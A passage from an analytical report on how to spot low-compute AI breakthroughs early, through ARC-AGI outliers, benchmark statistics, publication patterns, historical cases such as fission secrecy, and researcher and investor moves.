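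ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, though it scored only 2% on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as HRM's hierarchy. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that eight layers of the fast module alone performed about as well as four layers of each module. The outer loop mattered much more, especially during training.

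Most of the score came from memorising solutions to the particular puzzles in the test. This was allowed because each ARC puzzle comes with worked examples, and the model trained on those, not on the hidden answers. But the model had mostly learned a set of specific rules, and practice on one puzzle helped little with others.

The Tiny Recursive Model, released later in 2025, kept the repeated refinement but replaced the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. ARC Prize lists its scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting among 1,000 attempts added 10.75 percentage points. The model also received a label identifying each puzzle. When the researchers replaced the label with a blank or random one, the model got every puzzle wrong, though a person shown the worked examples would not need a label.

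A model with few parameters can still need a lot of compute if it uses them many times. The Tiny Recursive Model trained on four H100 chips for over 48 hours, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). At full rated speed, the four chips would perform about 7 × 10^20 FLOP in 48 hours. mvakde adds that the count of 7 million parameters leaves out more than 100 million others that store information about individual puzzles.

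In March 2026 mvakde matched these scores much more cheaply, by training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU, which cost 67 cents to rent. The model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, without repeated refinement. Removing either the label for each puzzle or the three-dimensional position encoding cut the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24%. Reaching 44% took only well-known improvements and a sensible way of representing the grids, though mvakde had expected 45% to require new ideas.

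The cheapest outlier is AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). It searches for short rules that reproduce a task's worked examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of CPU time and costing $0.000035 per task.

### The ARC Prize contest

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest that limits compute directly. Entries run on the contest's hardware without internet access, so they can't call commercial models. Entrants must publish their code before they receive official scores on the hidden tasks.

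*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the contest attracted 1,455 teams in 2025 and that the best ARC-AGI-2 score was 24%, at $0.20 a task. The winners, two researchers at NVIDIA, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model using many synthetic puzzles and test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's worked examples before answering. ARC Prize (2025) reported that an unrestricted system had reached 54% at $30 a task, which is a little more than twice the score at 150 times the cost.

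ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and that four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules or programs, and to test-time adaptation, but gives little detail about the winning entries. He says more about the paper prize winners, Alexis Fox and colleagues, who gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. The winning code is public, so other researchers can run ablations on Chen's system, as they did on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

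The rise from 24% to 91% is less surprising because larger systems had already scored that high. The Decoder described ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and IntuitionLabs puts an unrestricted system at 97.9% by April. Chen's result, about eight months later, fits the second stage of OpenAI's pattern. The contest also limits compute only during the test, so entrants can start from models that someone else trained at great expense, as NVIDIA's researchers did. The $0.20 doesn't include the cost of that training.

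GPT-6 Astra set the ARC-AGI-3 record in the standard harness in September, scoring 62.7% in a run that cost ARC Prize about $26,000. Contest entries closed on 2 November, so a system running offline on contest hardware passed that score within two months. The comparison is rough because the contest uses different hidden games and entrants can write software tailored to this kind of game. GPT-6 Astra had also scored far higher in OpenAI's own harness, so the winning entry didn't show a new ability.

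### Whether the methods worked outside puzzles

The best evidence that any of these methods carries over to other abilities comes from Sapient Intelligence. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes the original Hierarchical Reasoning Model as a task-specific reasoning engine that couldn't generate open-ended text. Wang, Liu and colleagues adapted it to language in *HRM-Text* (2026). They trained a version with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens for about $1,500. Training used 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and performed about as well as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The team estimates that those models took 96 to 432 times as much compute to train.

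The new design would count as an algorithmic breakthrough if it explained all of that gap, but the team also changed the training. Language models usually learn to predict every word of ordinary text. The team trained HRM-Text only on questions or instructions paired with answers, and only to predict the answers. It could also process the whole question at once instead of strictly from left to right. The table shows the results as the researchers added each change to a 1-billion-parameter transformer while holding training compute fixed. GSM8K is a test of mathematical word problems.

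| Change | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (predicts questions and answers) | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Predicts only the answers | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Also takes in the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| Also uses the hierarchical design | 60.7% | 84.5% |

The hierarchical design accounts for 7.5 of the 20 points gained on MMLU. This overstates its advantage, because a transformer with 3 billion parameters reached 56.7% with about the same compute. The design seems to help with language, but the comparison at equal compute is no evidence that it alone produces a 100-fold gain.

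Case and Danger also used a version of AlexNot to rediscover known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy data. So the method works on more than coloured grids, but finding short formulas is still a narrow ability. The evidence for the 67-cent transformer and the contest winners so far comes only from ARC tasks.

### Innocent causes and how to check for them

A system may have trained on the test. The answers to the public ARC puzzles are on the internet, so mvakde considers language models' scores on them useless. A system trained from scratch on a published set of puzzles carries less risk, though its designer can still tune it to the public tasks. Running the system on hidden tasks written after its training ended can check for this. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen's score came from hidden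 tasks, which makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation.

Distillation is harder to rule out, because it can raise a small model's score even if the model has never seen the test. The risk is greatest when large models could already do the task, as with ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. It also applies to HRM-Text, because if stronger models had written the answers in its training data, its compute total would omit much of the compute used to produce that data. A tester can ask where every training example came from and retrain the system without any that another model produced. If the score collapses, the stronger model probably supplied much of the ability. The same test would detect gains from synthetic puzzles that closely imitate the benchmark.

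Narrow specialisation explains many outliers. According to The Decoder, Poetiq, the company behind the 54% system, acknowledged that its ARC solver was specialised but said the larger system that produced it was meant for general use. Testing the finished solver on other tasks isn't enough to show whether the underlying method is general, because a general method can produce a specialised model. A better check is to retrain the same method on an unrelated task, with as little redesign as possible, and compare it with an ordinary method that uses equal compute. Wang and colleagues did much of this for language.

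A system can also use far more computation when answering than its training figures suggest. A 50-million-parameter transformer described in *arc tiny transformer models* solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks when it answered directly. With test-time training and 128 candidate answers for each puzzle, it scored 47.75%, where a task counted as solved if either of the model's two best answers was right. Testers should count all operations from the start of training to the final answer and also report the score from a single direct attempt.

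Even the total can be misleading, because the model trained on all 400 test puzzles together. The 67 cents covered both training and answering, which works out to less than a fifth of a cent per puzzle, but someone with only one puzzle to solve couldn't get that price. When mvakde trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%.

Finally, the way a benchmark turns ability into a score can make steady progress look sudden. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-shaped curve:

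score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Benchmarks with questions of similar difficulty have a steep curve, because a model that can answer one question can soon answer most of them. The table assumes capability grows steadily at 0.55 units a year, the rate the paper found for leading models. The two slopes are illustrative.

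| Time from a score of 50% | Score if α = 4 | Score if α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year before | 10% | 1% |
| 6 months before | 25% | 10% |
| 6 months after | 75% | 90% |
| 1 year after | 90% | 99% |

With the steeper curve, a score can go from 10% to 90% in a year without any change in the rate of progress. A tester can check for this by converting scores back into capability. If α is 4 for ARC-AGI-2, the contest's rise from 24% to 91% equals 0.87 units, or about 19 months of normal frontier progress made in roughly a year. If α is 8, the rise equals less than ten months, so the contest result might not reflect any acceleration.

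### Detecting an acceleration statistically

Converting scores requires estimates of C, D and α, which can't be made from a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimated them by fitting the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

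The scale also gives a way to measure low-compute outliers. The paper relates capability to training compute, F, with a simple equation:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. A model with an unusually high b is an outlier. For three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, so a 100-fold compute-equivalent gain would raise capability by 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77 units, which is 17 months of frontier progress. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across those generations, so a jump of 0.77 units could reflect anywhere from a 50-fold to a 630-fold gain.

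To detect an acceleration, the researchers looked only at capability over time. They fitted the scores of leading models with two straight lines that meet at a break point, and counted an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper. They tested this on simulated data, because that was the only place they knew when progress had really changed. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a quarter of them. Capability grew by 0.55 units a year, and in one example that rate doubled from 2027.

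With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if every model sped up. The size of the acceleration made little difference to the delay. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did, so an advance that one company kept to itself would probably take longer to detect.

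The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on noise and the length of the data. If 38% were the yearly rate of false alarms and the method caught every breakthrough, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.6, so an alarm would raise a 2% chance of a breakthrough to only 5%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to choose what to investigate.

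On real data, the analysis found the acceleration of April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the alarm threshold of 2, so the strongest known case wouldn't have triggered an alarm. A lower threshold would have caught it but produced more false alarms.

This method would also miss most of the small systems described above. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and avoided models heavily optimised for one test. These choices keep puzzle-solving systems from distorting the scale, but they also exclude the experimental systems in which a low-compute idea might first appear. The method is better suited to showing that an advance has already reached leading models.

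The paper partly checks those models for narrow specialisation by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that major companies report with estimates from benchmarks they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates only 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A much larger gap for one new model would suggest that its developer had trained it for the tests.

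### How much warning an outlier gives

Low-compute outliers are too common to be a useful sign of a breakthrough by themselves. At least six appeared between June 2025 and December 2026, including the two small reasoning models, the 67-cent transformer, AlexNot, HRM-Text and the contest winners, and none has yet proved to be a breakthrough. If such results appear every year even without a breakthrough, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and seeing another one is little evidence. A more useful sign would be an outlier that holds up after the checks above and does something no larger model could already do. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model came closest, because it beat large language models on hard Sudokus and mazes, but ordinary programs have long been able to solve both.

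Whoever builds the system sees the result first. In mvakde's case, that was one blogger with a rented gaming GPU. Once a result is published, others can check it quickly. ARC Prize published its ablations of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on 15 August 2025, about two months after the model appeared. Repeating the 67-cent experiment would take an afternoon. A government office with a few engineers and a modest budget could check every serious outlier this way.

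The lead time is harder to predict. Sapient Intelligence took about 11 months to go from a puzzle-solving model to a small language model, and several years passed between the transformer's translation results and the first widely used chatbots. A company with many chips could scale up a published method much faster, and the contest's open-code rule makes that easier.

The graph could reveal a new method that tests of leading models would miss because its best score was still far below the frontier. Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive for years because LLMs do everything better. But LLMs trained with only 10^18 FLOP are poor at most things, so a method that clearly beat them at that level would stand out. Finding it would require contests at very low compute that count the compute used for training as well as for answering. mvakde suggests turning the first two ARC tests into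 measures of sample efficiency by banning synthetic data. A high score under that rule would be much harder to attribute to distillation or to practice on imitation puzzles.

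## Changes in published research

The people who built the most striking small systems mostly described them openly, in papers or blog posts. A new method might be published well before it scores highly on any benchmark. Someone following the literature could look for a paper describing the method, a burst of work on one idea, or a group that suddenly stops publishing on a subject.

### A paper that contains the breakthrough

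The LSTM, the design that transformers later replaced, is a well-documented example of slow recognition. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997. Earlier networks that read sequences struggled to learn from anything more than a few steps back, because the training signal faded, and the LSTM largely fixed this. Its inventors tested it on small artificial puzzles, some of which required remembering a symbol for about 1,000 steps. LSTMs won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009. Wide commercial use came about 18 years after the paper, when Google adopted them for voice search in 2015 and for translation in 2016.

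Slow recognition was only part of the reason. In the meantime, researchers improved the design, and chips became fast enough to train large versions. A method that ran well on one gaming GPU wouldn't have to wait for better chips. The transformer caught on much faster. The 2017 paper introducing it reported record translation scores, and by the end of 2018 both OpenAI and Google had built language models on the design. Readers could compare those scores with existing systems, whereas most people could learn very little from results on a puzzle about remembering symbols.

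Researchers sometimes miss the importance of their own results. In June 1940 the physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported that uranium struck by neutrons could turn into a new element, neptunium. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history of early secrecy about fission, recounts that they didn't see the connection with nuclear weapons. But Louis Turner at Princeton had recently predicted that the same process would lead to another new element, later named plutonium, that could undergo fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested that the journal should never have printed the neptunium paper. They recognised its importance quickly because they already knew which result would matter, which supports having an office list such results in advance.

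### Bursts of work on one idea

Automated methods mostly look at how papers relate to one another, because this is easier to measure than the quality of an idea.

| Method | What it measures | When it becomes useful |
|---|---|---|
| Citation clusters | Groups of papers that cite the same earlier work, or that later papers cite together | After several related papers appear |
| Term bursts | Words or phrases that suddenly appear in a larger share of papers | After several groups adopt the same term |
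| Novelty score | How unusual the combination of sources in a paper's reference list is | On publication |
| Disruption score | Whether later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on | Often about five years after publication |

The disruption score uses this formula:

disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60, the score is 0.2. A high score suggests that the paper has replaced earlier work as a starting point. Historians can use the score, but it is nearly useless as a warning because it depends on papers that later researchers have yet to write.

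Novelty scores are available immediately but are weak evidence. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues studied 17.9 million papers and found that those with mostly conventional sources and a few unusual combinations were about twice as likely as average to be among the top 5% most cited. A likelihood ratio of about 2 would raise a 2% chance of a breakthrough to only about 4%, and highly cited papers are far more common than breakthroughs.

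A system called DELPHI did better in a retrospective test. James Weis and Joseph Jacobson (2021) trained it to predict which biotechnology papers would become influential from changes in the network of papers, authors and citations around them. It identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. This shows that such a system can miss few important advances, but a test on 20 successes doesn't measure how many false alarms it gives. DELPHI aimed to find the top 5% of papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv, the largest server for papers posted before peer review (preprints), received 42,152 papers in October 2026. Selecting 5% of them would leave about 2,100 to investigate.

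In September 2011, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, launched a programme called FUSE, according to an official announcement reproduced by SmartData Collective (2011). IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* describes software that would read papers and patents in English and at least two other languages, group related documents, nominate emerging technical areas and give evidence for each choice. The programme was based on the assumption that new technologies leave detectable traces in the literature as they emerge.

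RPI's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, a page from one of the research teams, defines emergence as a process in which new ideas arise, mature and, in good conditions, prove feasible and have an impact. Software could detect most of that process and still be too late to warn anyone. IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* lists lead time, accuracy, and rates of false alarms and misses among the agency's measures for its forecasting programmes. IARPA's public description of FUSE doesn't give these figures, so we can't say that FUSE outperformed simpler methods. A later programme, ForeST, built on FUSE by turning signs in the literature into forecasting questions. IARPA planned to involve more than 10,000 scientists and engineers in writing and settling these questions, which suggests that it still wanted human judgement about what the signs meant.

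Code releases and independent replications are stronger evidence than citations because someone has to get the method working, but they mainly show that a result is real. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model prompted a burst of such work, and no breakthrough has followed so far.

A low-compute breakthrough might not cause a burst. If the final stage takes 30 person-years over two years, as in the slowest version of Byrnes's scenario, it needs only 15 researchers. They might write a few dozen papers over those two years, while arXiv would receive about a million at October's rate.

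### More papers than anyone can read

The number of papers is rising quickly, largely because AI tools make them easier to write. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the announcement of arXiv's new limits, that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators. Submissions to the cs.AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026), a Chinese technology reporter.

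This growth alone can set off a simple burst detector. A topic that kept the same share of cs.AI papers would have grown more than sixfold since 2024, even without any new ideas. A detector should track a topic's share of papers instead of the number of papers about it. That won't remove the problem, because AI tools also make it easy for many authors to write minor variations on whatever is fashionable. arXiv has also complained of "salami papers", which split one study into several papers.

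On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, including rejected ones. Submissions still rose about 4% in October, to a record 42,152. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, while a lone researcher can't. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the scientific record. The limit may slightly reduce the noise for anyone looking for breakthroughs, but it also gives lone researchers a reason to post results elsewhere. The 67-cent transformer appeared on a blog, so an office that searched only arXiv could have missed it.

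Spending one minute on every October submission would take about 700 hours, which is a manageable month's work for four to five full-time staff. Recognizing a breakthrough is harder, because a reader who didn't know what to look for would have dismissed the LSTM after a minute.

AI tools could read every paper in full, but they can't yet reliably judge which papers are important. *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI* tested leading models on 4,760 scientific events that occurred after a fixed knowledge cutoff. The models could pick out plausible research directions from a set of alternatives, but couldn't reliably predict which would succeed. A screening tool with this weakness would pass many sensible papers and do little to help readers choose among them.

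Testing such tools on famous old papers would exaggerate their skill, because a model's training data may reveal which ones became famous. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for scientific forecasting, instead gives models the scientific record up to a fixed date and has them predict what comes next. Zimmer (2026) reports that the US defence research agency DARPA funded a narrower project, SCORE, to build AI systems that predict whether studies will hold up. Such systems could filter out unreliable papers, but most of the remaining papers wouldn't be breakthroughs.

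AI screening looks more promising for the narrower job of finding results that experts have listed in advance. A model could extract the method, data, compute and comparison system from every paper and search for matches. Cremer and Whittlestone criticise existing projects that track AI progress for collecting many indicators without systematically working out which matter most. One useful entry would be a system that clearly beats a language model trained with the same small amount of compute. This wouldn't require the model to rate a paper's importance, and staff could rerun the few experiments that matched. The search would still miss a breakthrough that produced none of the listed results.

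### When researchers stop publishing

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, drew the best-known inference from a gap in published research. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. He joined the air force after Germany invaded the Soviet Union but kept trying to follow uranium research. According to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that their governments were secretly working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

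Flyorov was right about the American papers. In mid-1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee, which had no government involvement, withheld sensitive papers and shared them privately. Some would have been very useful to other countries. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, for example, had found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to help sustain a reaction in a reactor. German scientists wrongly ruled carbon out and never obtained enough of the rare material they chose instead. The secrecy protected the measurement but left a gap in the journals that Flyorov noticed. *Physical Review* printed the papers on plutonium's discovery only after the war (APS News, 2024).

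The silence was evidence that projects existed, but not of how far they had got. Flyorov suspected the Germans as well as the British and Americans. When he went to Germany with a Soviet mission in 1945, he and his colleagues found that the German project was not very advanced, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Silence can also have an innocent cause. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to Flyorov's 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb. The bookseller suggests the Soviet Union's non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany at the time as another explanation for the lack of response.

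Flyorov wrote his letter more than three years before the first atomic test, which was plenty of warning, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the letter probably would not have been enough by itself. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible, and Stalin approved a modest programme later in 1942. He made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

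The inference worked because physicists normally published. Soviet weapons work was secret from the start, so there was no drop in publication to notice. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 from a long-range detection system, and knew nothing of the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in 1953.

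Leading AI companies now resemble the Soviet weapons programme more than pre-war physics in this respect, because they withhold most important technical results for commercial reasons. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI omitted the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. To illustrate, suppose a company publishes nothing about its best methods in 95% of ordinary years and 99% of years with a breakthrough. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.04, so an observer could learn almost nothing from the company's silence.

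Silence is a stronger sign of a breakthrough when it comes from researchers who usually publish, such as a university group. But these groups can also stop publishing on a subject because students graduate, grants end, the topic goes out of fashion, or researchers leave for companies. Suppose an office follows 500 academic groups, one of which has made a breakthrough, and each of the others has a 20% chance of dropping its subject that year. About 100 groups would stop publishing on their subject for ordinary reasons. The office could narrow the list by looking for groups that reported an unusually good result just before they stopped.

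Flyorov had a much clearer sign because researchers across a whole field stopped publishing in several countries. Many independent groups are unlikely to abandon a promising subject at once without a common cause. If AI researchers agreed to withhold work on a dangerous method, outsiders might notice in the same way. A small team that kept its own discovery secret would leave a much smaller gap in the published research.

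### Toy models that anyone could read

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the decisive early work to be toy models posted on sites such as arXiv. If he is right, governments, companies and interested amateurs could all read about the method at the same time, and almost none of them would recognise it as a breakthrough. The LSTM, which was first tested on toy puzzles, shows that this can happen, but a single case can't show that it is likely.

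Byrnes also gives reasons to expect searches to fail. He says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "robustness", "controllability" or "interpretability". He thinks most of these researchers are sincere. A search for papers about advanced AI could miss their papers, and an official who noticed one might find it reassuring. Some of the necessary knowledge may not be in AI papers. Byrnes expects that once researchers broadly understand how the brain learns, they will be able to fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers, which would let them finish quickly without publishing much more.

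Byrnes thinks a toy model might appear in a paper years before superintelligence, but the useful lead time depends on whether someone recognises the paper's importance before the rest of the field does. Publicising that discovery could be dangerous, since he thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known.

Physicists had a similar problem in 1939. Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist in New York, asked a French team to withhold measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. The team refused and published in April. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and it prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany. An office that found a promising toy model would therefore do better to contact its author privately and repeat the experiment at several sizes before drawing attention to it. Repeating a toy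 experiment takes few resources, but if the method does nothing impressive until its last component is in place, as Byrnes expects, the tests may not distinguish it from other toy models.

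## Movement of researchers and money

A researcher who doesn't publish an idea may still leave a well-paid job to pursue it, hire people who share an unusual specialty, or show private results to investors. Outsiders can often see these choices even when they don't know what the idea is.

### What a move can reveal

A researcher's move is informative only if the researcher knows something that outsiders don't and people without that knowledge seldom make the same move. The second condition is harder to meet, because researchers also change jobs for better pay, after disputes, or out of concern about safety. Investors may back them because they are famous or because other investors are doing so.

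Even the first condition can fail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change rather than the next word. But he had publicly described this approach in 2022, so outsiders learned little about it from his departure.

Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI is more suggestive. He was its chief scientist until 2024, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month after leaving. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that he had identified "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on". That sounds as if he had a private idea, but other explanations fit too. He had helped to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (余, 2026), so he may have left because of that dispute. SSI also promised to keep safety ahead of capabilities,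 so he may have left over safety.

Sutskever's reputation could explain the money invested in SSI. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* reports that his track record attracted investors. The Decoder found no clear justification for the valuations of either SSI or Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, co-founded.

New companies of this kind are also too common to be a useful sign by themselves. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) names seven "neolabs", new companies working on advanced AI, and dates the wave to the past two years, which is about 3.5 a year. If they appear at random at that rate, there is a 97% chance of seeing at least one in a year without any breakthrough. Even if every breakthrough led to a new company, seeing one in a given year would have a likelihood ratio of only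 about 1.03.

### Companies that bet against scaling

Several well-known researchers have founded companies on the view that simply enlarging language models won't be enough.

| Company | Bet | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Models that generalise much better, perhaps by learning more as the brain does | $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in early 2025, a reported $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026 | No published research or product by late August 2026 |
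| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without any human examples to imitate | $1.1 billion in April 2026 | Only hiring and a computing deal in the news by September 2026 |
| Core Automation | New learning algorithms, and designs that scale better than transformers | Seeking up to $500 million in August 2026 | No commercial product as of May 2026 |

SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion between its first two rounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. Investors may have seen impressive private results, or they may have been competing to back a famous founder, and we can't tell which from the valuation alone.

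Ineffable is the closest of the three to what Byrnes expects. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and the company wants to build a system that learns everything from its own experience. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." Its seed round, which Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) calls Europe's largest, valued the company at $5.1 billion.

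Core Automation's founder, Jerry Tworek, worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left the company in January 2026. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that he wants to go beyond both pre-training and reinforcement learning. He and Silver are therefore betting on different methods, and at most one of them can be right about what current AI lacks.

Pathway, a fourth company, has more results to show. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says that transformers are poorly suited to learning from experience and that reasoning shouldn't have to take place in words. By September 2026 Pathway had a 150-million-parameter model with results on the ARC-AGI puzzles. But several small systems have done well on those puzzles without leading to a breakthrough, so Pathway's model needs the same checks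 as those systems.

None of the four companies had publicly demonstrated a breakthrough by the dates given here. A common rule of thumb for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a success rate of 1 in 6, or about 17%. With so few cases, that figure depends mostly on the rule. Even if half of such companies eventually succeeded, there would be about a 6% chance of all four failing. Two of the four were also less than a year old. The record is good evidence only against the idea that such moves usually lead to quick success.

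Thinking Machines is a useful comparison because it has released a large model. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) reports that the company had been in the news over the previous year mostly for its funding rounds and a partnership with Nvidia. Inkling, released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them at a time. Raschka noted some unusual design details but put it in roughly the same size class as existing Chinese models. Treating the company's fundraising as a sign of a breakthrough would have produced a false alarm.

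### When investors see the research

Nvidia's investment in SSI is better evidence than the earlier rounds because Nvidia examined the company's secret research before investing. Sutskever then announced that SSI had research worth scaling up. Nvidia employs many people who could judge such research, so it probably saw something promising.

However, Nvidia had other reasons to invest. SSI had mainly used Google's chips, and the deal moved it to Nvidia's. Nvidia had also made a similar deal with Thinking Machines, whose first model was not a breakthrough. An investment would be stronger evidence if it came from an investor with technical expertise and nothing to sell to the company, who had turned down similar companies after examining their research.

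The deal should also increase SSI's computing capacity tenfold within a year, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*. Compute tracking can detect an expansion of that size. A team that needed only the ten H100s Byrnes has in mind might never approach an investor, because it could pay for them from savings or a small grant.

### Testing a rumour

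On 30 June 2026 a commentator predicted that a team from OpenAI would soon announce a breakthrough in memory efficiency. No announcement clearly matches this prediction, though several come close.

- Subquadratic announced a model that could read far more text at once without much more compute. This fits the subject, but SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026) appeared on 5 May, eight weeks before the prediction.
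- Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July, as Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reported. The timing and the OpenAI connection fit, but the model wasn't a breakthrough in memory efficiency.
- TypeSafe, whose founder helped invent ChatGPT, came out of secrecy in September with a model for automating decisions in software, according to Daws (2026), in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic*. That is a different subject.
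- SSI was reportedly preparing a product that would overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time (גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, gives this description). But a better memory for past conversations isn't the same as using less memory, and on 26 August the product was still unreleased.

The prediction did not specify a company, measurement or deadline. "Memory" could mean the chip memory a model occupies, the amount of text it can read at once, or what it retains from earlier work. With so many former OpenAI staff running companies, some announcement would probably have fitted one of these meanings even without a breakthrough, so a match would have been weak evidence.

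机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), in Chinese, traces the more specific rumours about SSI that August. Early in the month, the investor Gavin Baker said SSI planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to what would be the year's most important new model. He didn't name its developer, but his firm had invested in SSI. Later that day the commentator Andrew Curran passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the top tier had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

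Three reports like these are much weaker evidence if they share a source. Suppose each is twice as likely to appear if there is a breakthrough than if there isn't. Three independent reports would multiply the odds of a breakthrough by 8, but three versions of one story would only double them. Casado's firm would also gain from excitement about SSI, so his praise would be likely whether or not the model was a breakthrough.

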